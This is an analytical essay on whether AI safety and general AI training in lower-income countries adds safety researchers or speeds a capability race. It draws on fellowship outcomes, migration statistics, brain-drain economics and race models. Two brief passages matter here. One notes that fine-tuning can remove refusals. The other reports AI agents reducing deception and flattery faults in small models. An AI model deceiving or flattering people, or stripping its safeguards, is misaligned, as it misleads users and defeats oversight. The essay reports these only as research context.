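None of these figures shows how people from lower-income countries fare compared with everyone else. MATS has compared fellows by gender and race but not by country, Clay published results by fellowship, and BlueDot gave one total for its cohort.

An overall average could hide poor results for graduates from lower-income countries. If four of the 72 people in MATS's 2024 survey had come from these countries and all four had left the field, MATS could still have reported 78 per cent in safety work. But even if a smaller share of these graduates work in safety, a course could increase their chances of doing so more than it does for others, if they had no other way into the field.

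MATS and BlueDot could ask applicants for their nationality and country of residence, then publish results for lower-income countries as a group to protect the privacy of people in small cohorts. They would also need to record where graduates later work, because application data wouldn't show who had moved. The closing speaker at the Bogotá hackathon, for example, was a Colombian engineer who does alignment research at OpenAI, outside Colombia.

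## Where graduates of general AI programmes go, and who emigrates

Safety programmes in lower-income countries train dozens of people at a time, while general AI programmes reach thousands. The Deep Learning Indaba's main event and its local offshoots drew about 7,000 people in 2025. If taking part changed the careers of one in 200, that would be 35 people, more than Condor Camp taught at its South African camp. Some of the 35 might join safety teams and others frontier labs, so a small change in that split could matter more than the results of a whole safety course.

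### The Deep Learning Indaba

Much of the Indaba's help for individuals comes from mentors. The organisers arranged 135 mentoring pairs in 2025. Of these, 54 helped teams enter a contest for project ideas and 20 helped authors prepare research papers. The organisers also gave 390 people grants to travel to Kigali. They chose teams in 47 countries to run local events, with grants averaging about $2,000. Of these events, 44 went ahead.

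Many participants are years away from a senior job. The Deep Learning Indaba lists 122 undergraduates, 138 master's students and 98 doctoral researchers at its Kigali event. This partly explains why its organisers have so little systematic evidence about participants' careers. They call this gap the main lesson of the year and say it has become more obvious as the event has grown.

In a survey taken just after the event, participants gave it 4.5 out of 5 for shaping their ideas about future study or careers, and many said they had found a thesis supervisor or started working with someone new. Finding a supervisor is a concrete gain for a student who had none. The score for career ideas is weaker evidence, because people tend to feel inspired at the end of a good conference and may not act on it.

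The winners and runners-up of the Indaba's 2025 prizes for doctoral and master's theses included a postdoctoral researcher at Rhodes University in South Africa, a lecturer at the University of the Witwatersrand and a doctoral student at Maseno University in Kenya. All three had stayed in Africa, but people who enter for a prize at an African conference are probably more likely than others to have stayed.

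The lecturer, Geraud Nangue Tasse, found ways for a learning system to combine tasks it already knows. For example, a robot that had learned to find blue objects and to find boxes could find a blue box without learning from scratch. The Indaba praised the thesis for helping to make such systems safer, more efficient and better at coping with new situations. Like interpretability, this research could count as both safety and capabilities work.

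### The African master's degrees

AMMI, the one-year degree that Facebook and Google paid to launch, teaches far fewer people for much longer. AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master's in Machine Intelligence* (2021) reported close to 200 graduates after three years. Vector Institute's *Vector hosts internship program for African machine learning students* mentions a class of 31 chosen from more than 1,000 applicants. In *African Masters in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Scholarship*, jnlandu (2024), a more recent student, describes a cohort of 15 people from nine countries.

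Neither AMMI nor AIMS seems to have published a breakdown of where graduates work, so the evidence is individual cases. Abigail Annkah, from the first class, joined Google Research, according to Brand Spur's *AIMS Partners with Google to Pursue Joint Research Interests* (2022). She is one of several AIMS researchers whom Google's lab in Accra has hosted. The Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, took some AMMI students as interns. Another graduate told AIMS that he wanted to use what he had learned to improve farming in Sudan.

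These cases are hard to classify. A researcher at Google in Accra works for a company that builds frontier models but may not contribute to them. An internship in Toronto could lead to a doctorate in Canada, a job at a lab or a post back in Dakar.

Moustapha Cissé, who founded AMMI, told Pan African Visions at the programme's launch in 2018 that his "secret dream" was for alumni to teach every course within five years. In 2024 alumni were not yet teaching every course, as jnlandu's teachers included Laurens van der Maaten and Jean-Philippe Vert, who were both established researchers before the degree existed. However, five years is barely enough time to finish a doctorate and find a lecturing job. AMMI says its alumni have mentored 669 students.

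The wider AIMS network gives some idea of where mathematically trained graduates go. AIMS South Africa's *A Community Spanning 42 African Countries* counts 1,151 graduates since 2003 and lists Standard Bank, FirstRand and the retailer Woolworths among their employers. In one recruitment round, Standard Bank hired 11 of the 14 AIMS candidates it interviewed. Other alumni lecture at South African universities or study for doctorates in Europe and the United States. AIMS South Africa gives no percentages for these paths, but if banks hire many of its graduates, much of this training adds to neither safety work nor a capability race.

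It is possible to follow up master's graduates in Africa. *83% of Graduates Gainfully Employed* reports on an Association of African Universities survey of 3,818 people with master's degrees from its centres of excellence, most of them in subjects other than AI. The survey found that 83 per cent had jobs, and that about half of those had found them before graduating. AMMI has far fewer graduates and could look up every one, as BlueDot did with its 2022 cohort. To be useful here, the results would have to include each graduate's employer, country and kind of work.

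### What the companies pay for

Google DeepMind gave $4.5 million for a master's in AI for Science at AIMS South Africa. According to Ekeke in *A new generation of African talent brings cutting-edge AI to scientific challenges*, the money pays for scholarships, equipment and computing power, and the company's researchers mentor students. The programme is small. Of the 29 students who graduated in November 2024, 11 had taken the AI for Science stream, according to Camara (2024) in *AIMS South Africa Newsletter November 2024*.

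Ekeke, who runs education partnerships at Google DeepMind, profiles three members of the first class. One hopes to make farming more sustainable, another wants to predict the spread of dengue fever, and the third is looking for faint radio signals from the early universe. None of them describes a plan to build frontier models or work on AI safety, but a sponsor will naturally choose appealing examples, and students may change their plans when they get a job offer.

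Google.org, Google's charitable arm, is giving $4 million to the FATE Foundation, a Nigerian non-profit, for a larger scheme. The foundation will work with AIMS to train lecturers and supply teaching materials for Google DeepMind's AI Research Foundations courses. Students build a language model from scratch and then fine-tune it, according to *Broadening advanced AI education across Africa* (Eusebe and Yeh, 2026).

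A student builds the model by repeatedly training it to predict the next piece of text and adjusting its internal numbers whenever it is wrong. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Engineers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, to make it better at writing software, or to remove refusals that someone else put in. Students who finish the course will understand how safeguards work, but they may not have been taught why safeguards matter.

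Safety is barely mentioned in the descriptions of these courses. Eusebe and Yeh say that the company's "responsible innovation principles" guide the teaching, but do not mention lessons on testing models for dangerous behaviour. The two AMMI courses that jnlandu names are computer vision and kernel methods, which are techniques for finding complicated patterns in data. The Indaba covers more, with workshops on ethics, data governance and trustworthy AI. But course titles are an imperfect guide to what is taught, since a good lecturer on computer vision may spend a week on why such systems fail.

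AMMI could add a safety course fairly easily, because visiting lecturers teach its courses in short blocks. BlueDot's 2022 course seems to have changed the career direction of up to 6 per cent of the people it accepted. At that rate, a safety course for a class of 30 would add about two safety workers a year. The figure would probably be lower, since BlueDot's students had all applied to study AI alignment and AMMI's students had not. But AMMI already pays for its students' housing and tuition, so the extra cost would be little more than the lecturer's time.

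Sponsors also influence courses through the people who run them. Cissé led Google's AI centre in Accra while directing AMMI. Ulrich Paquet, a Google DeepMind research scientist, heads AIMS South Africa until 2027 and is a trustee of the Indaba. These links help students get advice and references, and help Google spot good recruits early. The Indaba depends less on any one sponsor, since its largest donor provides less than 15 per cent of its budget.

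### How many people leave

Three recent sets of figures describe emigration, but they count very different groups of people.

The narrowest data come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses records from the company Zeki. Zeki identifies people by their published research, datasets and AI models. India had 50,460 of these AI authors and inventors in 2025, more than any other country in the data except the United States. It also had the largest net outflow, which the index gives as -16.9.

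Some newspapers repeated that number without a unit. ETV Bharat's *India Holds World's 2nd Largest AI Talent Pool* (2026) printed it under a headline saying that much of India's talent was leaving. But the number is a count of people, and Stanford HAI labels it a 12-month rolling average. Multiplying each country's 2025 value by 12 gives a whole number, apart from rounding, so the values are almost certainly monthly averages. India therefore lost about 17 people a month, or 203 over the year, which is 0.4 per cent of its AI authors and inventors. Brazil's figure of -3.58 means it lost 43 people over the year, also 0.4 per cent.

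These losses are small partly because of how Zeki finds people. A student who leaves Chennai after a first degree and publishes her first paper in California may never have been in the Indian count, in which case her move isn't recorded as a loss. The figures are also net, so 203 could be the difference between 1,200 departures and about 1,000 arrivals. Stanford HAI includes no sub-Saharan African country in this comparison.

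The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) covers more countries and a much wider group. It uses LinkedIn profiles to compare how many highly skilled workers left each country in 2022 with how many arrived. For every worker who moved to Nigeria, 3.12 left. The ratio was 3.35 in Bangladesh, 2.89 in India, 2.14 in South Africa, 2.08 in Brazil, 1.85 in the Philippines and 1.32 in Kenya.

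A ratio does not show how many people moved. Nigeria's would be 3.12 whether 312 people left and 100 arrived, or 31,200 left and 10,000 arrived. The ratio also does not distinguish between kinds of arrivals. Kenya's low ratio could mean that few Kenyans leave, or that many leave while foreign professionals come to Nairobi to work for international organisations.

The consulting firm BCG tracks 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree. In *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026), it reports that about 357,000 of them left India in 2025 and 132,000 moved there. The arrivals came mostly from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, which BCG takes as a sign that they were largely Indians coming home.

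| Source | Whom it counts | Figure for India |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI authors and inventors | net loss of about 203 in 2025 |
| World Bank | highly skilled people on LinkedIn | 2.89 departures for each arrival in 2022 |
| BCG | people with at least a bachelor's degree | 357,000 departures and 132,000 arrivals in 2025 |

BCG's net loss of 225,000 people is more than a thousand times Stanford HAI's, because most graduates who emigrate are not involved in AI research. BCG also has a category for "AI talent", which includes anyone who lists at least one skill such as data science, neural networks or Apache Hadoop, a program for handling large datasets. This could include someone who analyses sales for a supermarket. Moves between countries by people in this category fell by 12 per cent in 2025, to 315,000.

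Figures for the very best researchers look much worse for India. The World Bank cites a study by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that 7 per cent of the most elite AI researchers in 2022 came from India and almost none worked there. By comparison, 28 per cent were in the United States at the start of their careers and 57 per cent worked there. These figures are consistent with India's tiny net loss in the Zeki data if most of the future elite leave as students, before publishing anything. Master's programmes would then be teaching people at about the age when they leave.

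### What the LinkedIn figures miss

LinkedIn data cover only people who have a profile, and someone who hopes to work abroad has more reason to create one than a lecturer with a permanent post in Kampala. Some users also don't update their profiles after they move. In *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI*, World Bank researchers Liu and Khurana call the results a partial view and recommend combining them with official records and representative surveys.

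Migration figures also miss remote workers. An engineer who stays in Lagos and writes software for a company in San Francisco isn't counted as an emigrant, but the company still gets her labour. To someone worried about capability races, whom she works for matters much more than where she lives.

Migration figures also don't show what kind of work emigrants do. A Kenyan who joins the UK AI Security Institute and one who joins a frontier lab's training team each count as one departure from Kenya. Other countries also tend to count emigrants as their own once they have left. Launch Base Africa's *The 250m Researcher* (2025) makes this point about successful Africans abroad and calls the African researchers at companies such as Google and Meta outliers.

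### Brain drain and brain gain

When skilled workers emigrate, their home country loses their skills, which economists call brain drain. In *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in *Science*, Batista, Han and colleagues (2025) report that 91 per cent of Ethiopian-born people with doctorates live abroad. So do 62 per cent of the top 100 scorers in the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology.

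But the chance to emigrate can also persuade more people to study. Suppose that 100 people a year train as programmers in a country nobody can leave. A new visa makes the career more attractive, so 150 people train and 30 of them emigrate. The country now gains 120 programmers a year instead of 100. Economists call this brain gain. It happens only if some of the people who trained in the hope of leaving change their minds or can't get a visa.

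The clearest case is nursing in the Philippines. The United States expanded its visas for foreign nurses between 2000 and 2006, and 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there. Over the same period, 113,775 new nurses qualified in the Philippines, which left 86,940 more nurses at home. The totals alone don't prove that the visas caused the increase, since some of the new nurses would have trained anyway.

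Stronger evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies, which compare how two groups changed after a new policy that affected one much more than the other. If the groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts, the difference between their changes is the effect of the policy. One such study found that nine new nurses qualified for each additional nurse who moved abroad. Enrolment in nursing courses fell again when the United States cut back on visas.

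India's computing industry followed a similar pattern. When the United States issued more H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, more Indians learned computer science. Batista and colleagues report that when migration raised the earnings of Indians in the United States by 10 per cent, India's information technology employment rose by 5.8 per cent. Some workers came home when their visas ran out and helped move software production from the United States to India.

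Emigrants who return can also help colleagues who stayed. When an African scientist trained in the United States returns home, those colleagues publish 12 per cent more, because they gain knowledge and contacts. A researcher who spent three years at a testing organisation in London and then joined a university in Accra might have a similar effect on safety research there.

The gains are not guaranteed. Batista and colleagues warn that the hope of an American visa may draw students away from fields their country needs more, such as law, medicine or engineering. Some Filipinos who trained as nurses ended up working in call centres. Emigration can also harm an economy until it adjusts. After Eastern European countries joined the European Union and educated workers left, the productivity of domestic firms fell by 6 per cent, though it later recovered.

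### Whether this applies to AI researchers

Brain gain requires colleges that can take more students when demand rises. Filipino private colleges did this by opening new nursing courses, and India's large private college system can do the same for computing. AMMI cannot, because donors pay for a fixed number of places. It already turns away most applicants, and at AIMS South Africa about 70 people start an application for each place. If a degree has 30 places and ten graduates emigrate each year, only 20 will stay, even if the prospect of a job in London attracts more applicants. Sponsors could offset this loss by paying for more places, and Google.org's support for lecturers may help universities teach more students.

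People who stay also need jobs that use their skills. Margaret Ndung'u, then Kenya's digital economy minister, blamed Africa's loss of AI specialists largely on low local demand for them, according to Business Today Kenya's *AI revolution sparks a new wave of brain drain in Africa*. If she was right, training more people without creating jobs would mainly produce more emigrants, except in places such as Bangalore that already have many technology employers.

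Senior researchers are especially hard to replace. Nine new programmers may more than make up for one who leaves, but they cannot do the job of the only person in a country who knows how to test a large language model. Training a professor who can supervise doctorates takes more than a decade, compared with a few years for a nurse, and each professor who leaves reduces the number of students a university can teach. *AI Talent in Africa*, by the mobile phone operators' association GSMA, says that emigration to Europe and the Gulf is depleting the continent's senior expertise.

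GSMA also finds that Africa has too few specialists in evaluating AI systems, running them reliably and governing them. Evaluation and governance are central to assurance, so losing even a few of these specialists could hold back safety work. The hope of emigrating may do little to increase their numbers, since students who want jobs abroad will probably choose the skills that most foreign employers advertise for.

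The incentive to train may also be weakening. Stanford HAI's figure for net movement of AI authors and inventors into the United States fell from 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025. Other destinations may replace some of those opportunities. *Talent in, talent out*, a study of the movements of 1.6 million technical AI professionals by the think tank interface, found that more people trained in India were working abroad. If the chance of a job overseas does shrink, the experience of Filipino nursing suggests that fewer students will enrol.

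Brain gain is therefore plausible for ordinary programmers and data scientists in India, and perhaps in Brazil or the Philippines. It is much less likely for senior researchers, or for any AI specialist in a small, poor country. Batista and colleagues note that most research has covered large middle-income countries, and that poorer or more fragile ones may have different results.

Brain gain, even where it happens, does not settle the argument over capability races, because economists measure how emigration affects the country people leave, while critics of the training worry about what emigrants do when they arrive. India could gain thousands of programmers from the same visas that allow a few exceptional researchers to join a frontier lab. Indian regulators might then have more people to hire, even if the researchers might still speed up the lab's work.

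### The same cities for both kinds of work

Many AI researchers who move will go to places that have both safety groups and frontier labs. Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences for *Skilled and Mobile*. Of those living outside the United States, 58 per cent thought there was more than a one in four chance that they would move there within three years. The figure was 35 per cent for Britain and 28 per cent for Canada. When asked what mattered in choosing a country, 91 per cent mentioned professional opportunities.

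Most respondents already lived in North America or Western Europe, and the survey dates from 2019, so it is only a rough guide to where a new graduate from Dakar would go. But the respondents' three favourite destinations are also the countries where Anthropic's 2026 fellows had to live. MATS operates in Berkeley and London, close to several frontier labs. An emigrant with permission to work in one of these places no longer faces the visa barrier to safety fellowships.

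Emigration therefore makes both safety work and capabilities work easier to enter, and no one seems to have measured which gains more. The labs' pay and vacancies favour capabilities work, but meeting people who worry about AI can draw someone towards safety work, as it did Kidd. Emigrants to the Gulf are less likely to meet such people, because the main safety fellowships are elsewhere.

Safety organisations could recruit more of the emigrants who already live near them. A group in London that hired an AMMI graduate from a bank there would not have to pay for a visa, a flight or a year of basic training. If the bank could easily replace her, the field would gain a capable researcher and the bank would lose little. But she would not help a regulator in Accra unless she went home or advised it from abroad.

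## Whether more trained people speed up a capability race

A graduate can add to a capability race by helping to start a new frontier lab, which gives every other lab another rival, or by joining an existing lab and helping it move faster. A new lab can't compete without vast computing power, which existing labs already have.

### When another competitor makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of success and otherwise causes a disaster.

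A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all n teams start at the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the cut makes it more likely to cause a disaster if it does, so it also loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when s = µ/(en). If that fraction is more than 1, they take every precaution.

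An extra team raises n, the number of teams, and therefore lowers s, the level of safety each team chooses. If µ and e are both 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and has less reason to worry about what would happen if it won.

Extra teams do not always have this effect. When µ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking, so teams gain little by skipping precautions. With µ at 5 and e at 1, even five teams would take every precaution. Extra teams can also make a race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely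 to beat four rivals than one.

For lower-income countries, the most doubtful assumption is that a new team will be as capable, on average, as the existing ones, since a start-up in Accra would not be. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team, so a newcomer in sixth place would not affect it.

Extra labs also add to the danger in a more recent model, presented in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In this model, a lab that speeds up is more likely to win a commercial prize but bears only part of the extra risk of catastrophe. If the total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, each added lab makes the others race harder. If every lab instead brings its own risk, labs may put less into capability research as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases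 Gan calculated.

In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs followed a common rule on the pace of research, this would take 69 months. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example illustrates how a race works rather than predicting one.

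### Whether trained people can start a frontier lab

Gan calls computing power the main input to a frontier lab, and lower-income countries have very little of it. According to the World Bank, high-income countries account for 87 per cent of notable AI models. The only middle-income countries to have made any are China, with 13 per cent, India, with 0.2 per cent, and Argentina, with 0.1 per cent.

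Excluding China, low- and middle-income countries have 65 per cent of the world's people but only 1 per cent of the capacity of the 500 leading supercomputers. They have 16 per cent of the capacity in data centres where companies rent space. The World Bank calls its figures indicative because companies keep many details of their computing power secret.

A few companies also own most of the chips used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In May 2026 the largest single site, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, even a new team that matched the largest site would have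 to double its computing power within seven months to keep up.

Some large computing sites are in lower-income countries. Epoch AI lists one at Nusajaya in Malaysia with the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s in April 2026, and another, belonging to Oracle, at Batam in Indonesia with 84,000. But a graduate who lives nearby cannot train a model there without permission from whoever controls the chips. Using Epoch AI's records of notable models, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

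Skill can make up for some of a shortage of chips. The World Bank cites DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that used more efficient methods to substantially cut the cost of training an advanced model. A skilled team in São Paulo might do the same, so the worry about new competitors is a serious one. But rivals can copy an efficient method, and those with more chips will gain more from it.

A project can also aim to build general AI without being able to compete at the frontier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 projects to build human-level AI in 37 countries. Several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns, but few of those projects can have given the leading labs any reason to hurry.

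### India's national programme

India is the strongest evidence that a lower-income country could produce a frontier competitor. Its national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, pays for computing power, models and training. *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government has set up 27 data and AI labs. In August 2026 the government told parliament that it was backing 20 proposals for AI models, eight of them for small language models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The models already released include one with 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam AI.

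India's computing programme is still small beside a frontier lab. Singh (2026) reports in *India's AI compute race* that Indian researchers and companies can rent from a pool of more than 38,000 AI chips for about 65 rupees an hour each. If every chip matched an H100, the pool would equal 5 per cent of Prometheus and about 2 per cent of the 1.7 million H100s that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that many of the chips are better suited to running finished models than to training frontier ones.

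The government says it has approved 9.3 million hours of chip time, which seems too low. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cites an analysis that found 12.75 billion rupees in subsidies by October. That would come to more than 1,300 rupees an hour, about 20 times what users pay. The government may have meant days instead of hours, but even then, Prometheus could supply the same amount of computing in under two weeks.

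The programme is also short of money. The government cut its 2025–26 budget from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion and set aside 10 billion for the following year, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). Ten billion rupees is somewhat over $100 million, similar to the World Bank's figure for the cost of training GPT-4, a single model that OpenAI released in 2023.

Much of the work is also aimed at India's own needs. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes a new set of models that speak ten Indian languages and English. The models' developers gave 12 Indian scripts a shared alphabet so that a model can learn from similarities between languages written in different scripts. Sarvam, meanwhile, plans to run other developers' models, including several from China, for its customers.

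Indian researchers could still help others in a capability race. The Chariot team found a way to train models of three sizes together 62 per cent faster than training them separately. If the method also works for much larger models, frontier labs may adopt it.

Trained people would matter more if India obtained the chips. Subbarao says the country is short of researchers who can work on new architectures, training data and interpretability, and that general AI courses will not produce them. A doctoral programme in Bangalore could therefore eventually help create a competitor, but a summer school in Kigali is much less likely to, because its graduates would lack chips, money and experienced colleagues.

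### The break-even test

It is easier to see how training could add to a race by supplying existing labs. Let b be the good that one added safety worker does, and h the harm that one added capabilities worker does. A programme that adds S safety workers and C capabilities workers does more good than harm if S × b is greater than C × h. Dividing both sides by h gives the test:

S × R > C

Here R stands for b/h, which is the break-even ratio.

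Nobody has measured R. In the 2026 debate on Bergal's essay, someone from MATS guessed that R was probably close to 100 for typical researchers, though 10 would not be a crazy estimate. Someone who thinks a capabilities worker does as much harm as a safety worker does good would put R at 1.

The choice can determine whether a programme looks good or bad. The table shows three invented programmes with 100 trainees each. The score is S × R − C, so a score of −5 means the programme does as much net harm as five capabilities workers. The score excludes trainees who do neither kind of work or would have had the same job anyway.

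| Invented programme | Added safety workers | Added capabilities workers | Score if R = 1 | Score if R = 10 | Score if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fellowship | 16 | 2 | +14 | +158 | +1,598 |
| Student bootcamp | 4 | 6 | −2 | +34 | +394 |
| General AI degree | 1 | 15 | −14 | −5 | +85 |

At a ratio of 100, a programme would pass even if it sent 99 of its 100 trainees into capabilities work and one into safety. A ratio that high needs a strong argument, because almost no programme could fail. The choice of ratio matters less for MATS, which has about eight alumni in safety for every one in capabilities. MATS would pass at any ratio above one-eighth, provided it had caused both kinds of job in that proportion.

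### Where a ratio of ten could come from

One argument for a high ratio is that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities. A supporter in the same debate imagined a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, in which MATS adds 500 people to each group. The totals would rise to 10,500 and 1,500, so the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The supporter thought this much better, and considered an even split of trainees a very pessimistic assumption.

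Adding the 500 recruits enlarges the safety workforce of 1,000 by 50 per cent, but the capabilities workforce of 10,000 by only 5 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase in safety staff does as much good as a 1 per cent increase in capabilities staff does harm, ten safety workers offset 100 capabilities workers. R, the number of capabilities workers that one safety worker offsets, is then 10. For R to be 100, a 1 per cent increase in safety staff would have to do ten times as much good as a 1 per cent increase in capabilities staff does harm.

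Gan's model includes computing power but not staff, so a rough check has to assume that 5 per cent more capabilities staff has the same effect as 5 per cent more computing power for capabilities research, and that 50 per cent more safety staff has the same effect as 50 per cent more computing power for safety. The extra capabilities staff would then shorten the 18 months by about eight days and raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent (a figure Gan also took from the AI Futures Project) to about 75.6 per cent. The extra safety staff would make safety knowledge grow about 11 per cent faster and lower the chance to about 70 per cent.

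The model's cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk from each month, is a better measure for comparing the two effects. By that measure, the 500 safety workers do about eight times as much good as the 500 capabilities workers do harm, so R is about 8. R is close to 10 partly because the workforces in the example are so unequal. It would change if people were harder to replace with computing power in one kind of work than in the other.

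### A better ratio or a slower race

Even with both groups of recruits, the chance of catastrophe in that calculation would still be about 70 per cent, so a better ratio can leave the world in nearly as much danger as before.

Training more people can also bring a disaster closer if safety researchers have to finish before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose that building such an AI takes 40,000 person-years of capabilities work, and making it safe takes 6,000 person-years of safety work. With 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, the AI arrives after four years and the safety work takes six. With 500 more people in each group, the AI arrives after 3.8 years and the safety work takes four. The safety work still finishes too late, and the disaster happens about ten weeks sooner.

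If the safety work took only 5,000 person-years, however, the same recruits would prevent the disaster, because 1,500 people would finish it in 3.3 years. The original workforce would have taken five years, which is too late. So adding people to both sides can prevent the disaster or fail to, depending on how far behind the safety researchers are.

More staff cannot speed up every kind of safety work. A law might take four years to pass however many graduates the ministry hires. In Gan's model, half of the normal growth in safety knowledge comes with time and needs no dedicated computing power. When such work matters most, hiring more safety researchers can't easily make up for the months lost to a faster race.

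Another participant in the debate worried that much safety research makes only today's models reliable. If companies respond to each improvement by releasing something riskier, the safety researchers behind those improvements may add to the danger. They would then count as capabilities workers in the break-even test.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the view that safety research can slow a race. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop a technology, and faster progress on safety makes it easier for both to hold back. More safety researchers may therefore make restraint more likely. But racing can remain a stable outcome in the model even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology.

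### Training as a way to win users and allies

Training can also affect a race through politics. In September 2024 China presented an AI capacity-building plan at the United Nations and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It warned that these countries would otherwise turn to America's rivals.

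Companies have similar motives. The courses that Google.org is paying the FATE Foundation to spread across Africa use Google DeepMind's teaching materials. Students may well keep using the tools they learned with, and their employers may buy those tools.

Lower-income countries already supply many of the users. According to the World Bank, more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries in mid-2025, and Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam were among the largest sources. New users bring in revenue that a lab can spend on chips. But in Gan's model, customers and researchers compete for computing power, so serving a million more people in Lagos leaves less for research in the short run. If most of them use a free version, they might slow the lab down slightly.

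Training could have a larger effect on international rules. Gan finds that when one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so a rule that binds every lab achieves much more. Countries without a frontier lab have a strong reason to support such a rule, because they would suffer in a catastrophe and have little chance of winning the race. Officials who understand the risk could argue for it, but they might be less willing to if their country depended on one of the racing powers for its training, chips and cloud services.

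Fear of falling behind discourages restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. The same fear is common in countries far behind the frontier. In Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Sarvam co-founder Vivek Raghavan warns against relying on foreign models and calls for India to have its own.

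*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides experimental evidence that falling behind makes competitors less careful. It also analyses a simplified game in which each of two players must be either always safe or always unsafe. The only stable outcome is for both to be unsafe if the maximum chance of disaster is below about 52 per cent, and for both to be safe if it is above about 92 per cent. Between those figures either outcome is stable, so each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

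These results apply to competitors who could plausibly win. A Kenyan minister who fears falling behind might neglect safety rules for hospital software, which would be bad for patients, but couldn't skip tests on a frontier model because Kenya doesn't have one. An Indian minister could add somewhat more to the race by spending more on large models.

Training could also reduce hostility between countries, which lowers the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging rival projects. The Cape Town fellowship brings together researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, so it may help a little. But the same model implies that teams take greater risks when they know how capable everyone is, so it is safer for these researchers to share testing methods than details of the most powerful AI systems.

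### If AI takes over the research

People who need years of training may finish too late to speed up or slow down a race. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Others expect it to take much longer. Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate later that month, gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

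A student who begins a two-year master's degree in January 2027 will graduate at the end of 2028. If the first forecast is right, AI will be able to do the research she is training for by the time she graduates. If Erdil is right, she could have about 11 years of useful work. A 12-week course for an experienced engineer is less risky, because the engineer can start contributing within months.

Short timelines weaken the critics' case as well as the supporters', because they reduce both the harm and the good that new trainees can do. A lab whose AI systems do most of its research has little need for a new graduate, so training her will hardly speed up its work. In Gan's model, the same computing power produces research ten times as fast by the end of the 18 months, without any increase in staff. The break-even ratio will rise if AI takes over capabilities work first, and fall if it takes over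 safety work first.

AI may automate capabilities work first, because engineers can often test quickly whether a change has made a model better. But some safety work is just as easy to test. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A fellow in Manila looking for a better way to reduce one of these faults will have to compete with such agents.

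Choosing what to study seems harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two did about as well as guessing, and the third did worse.

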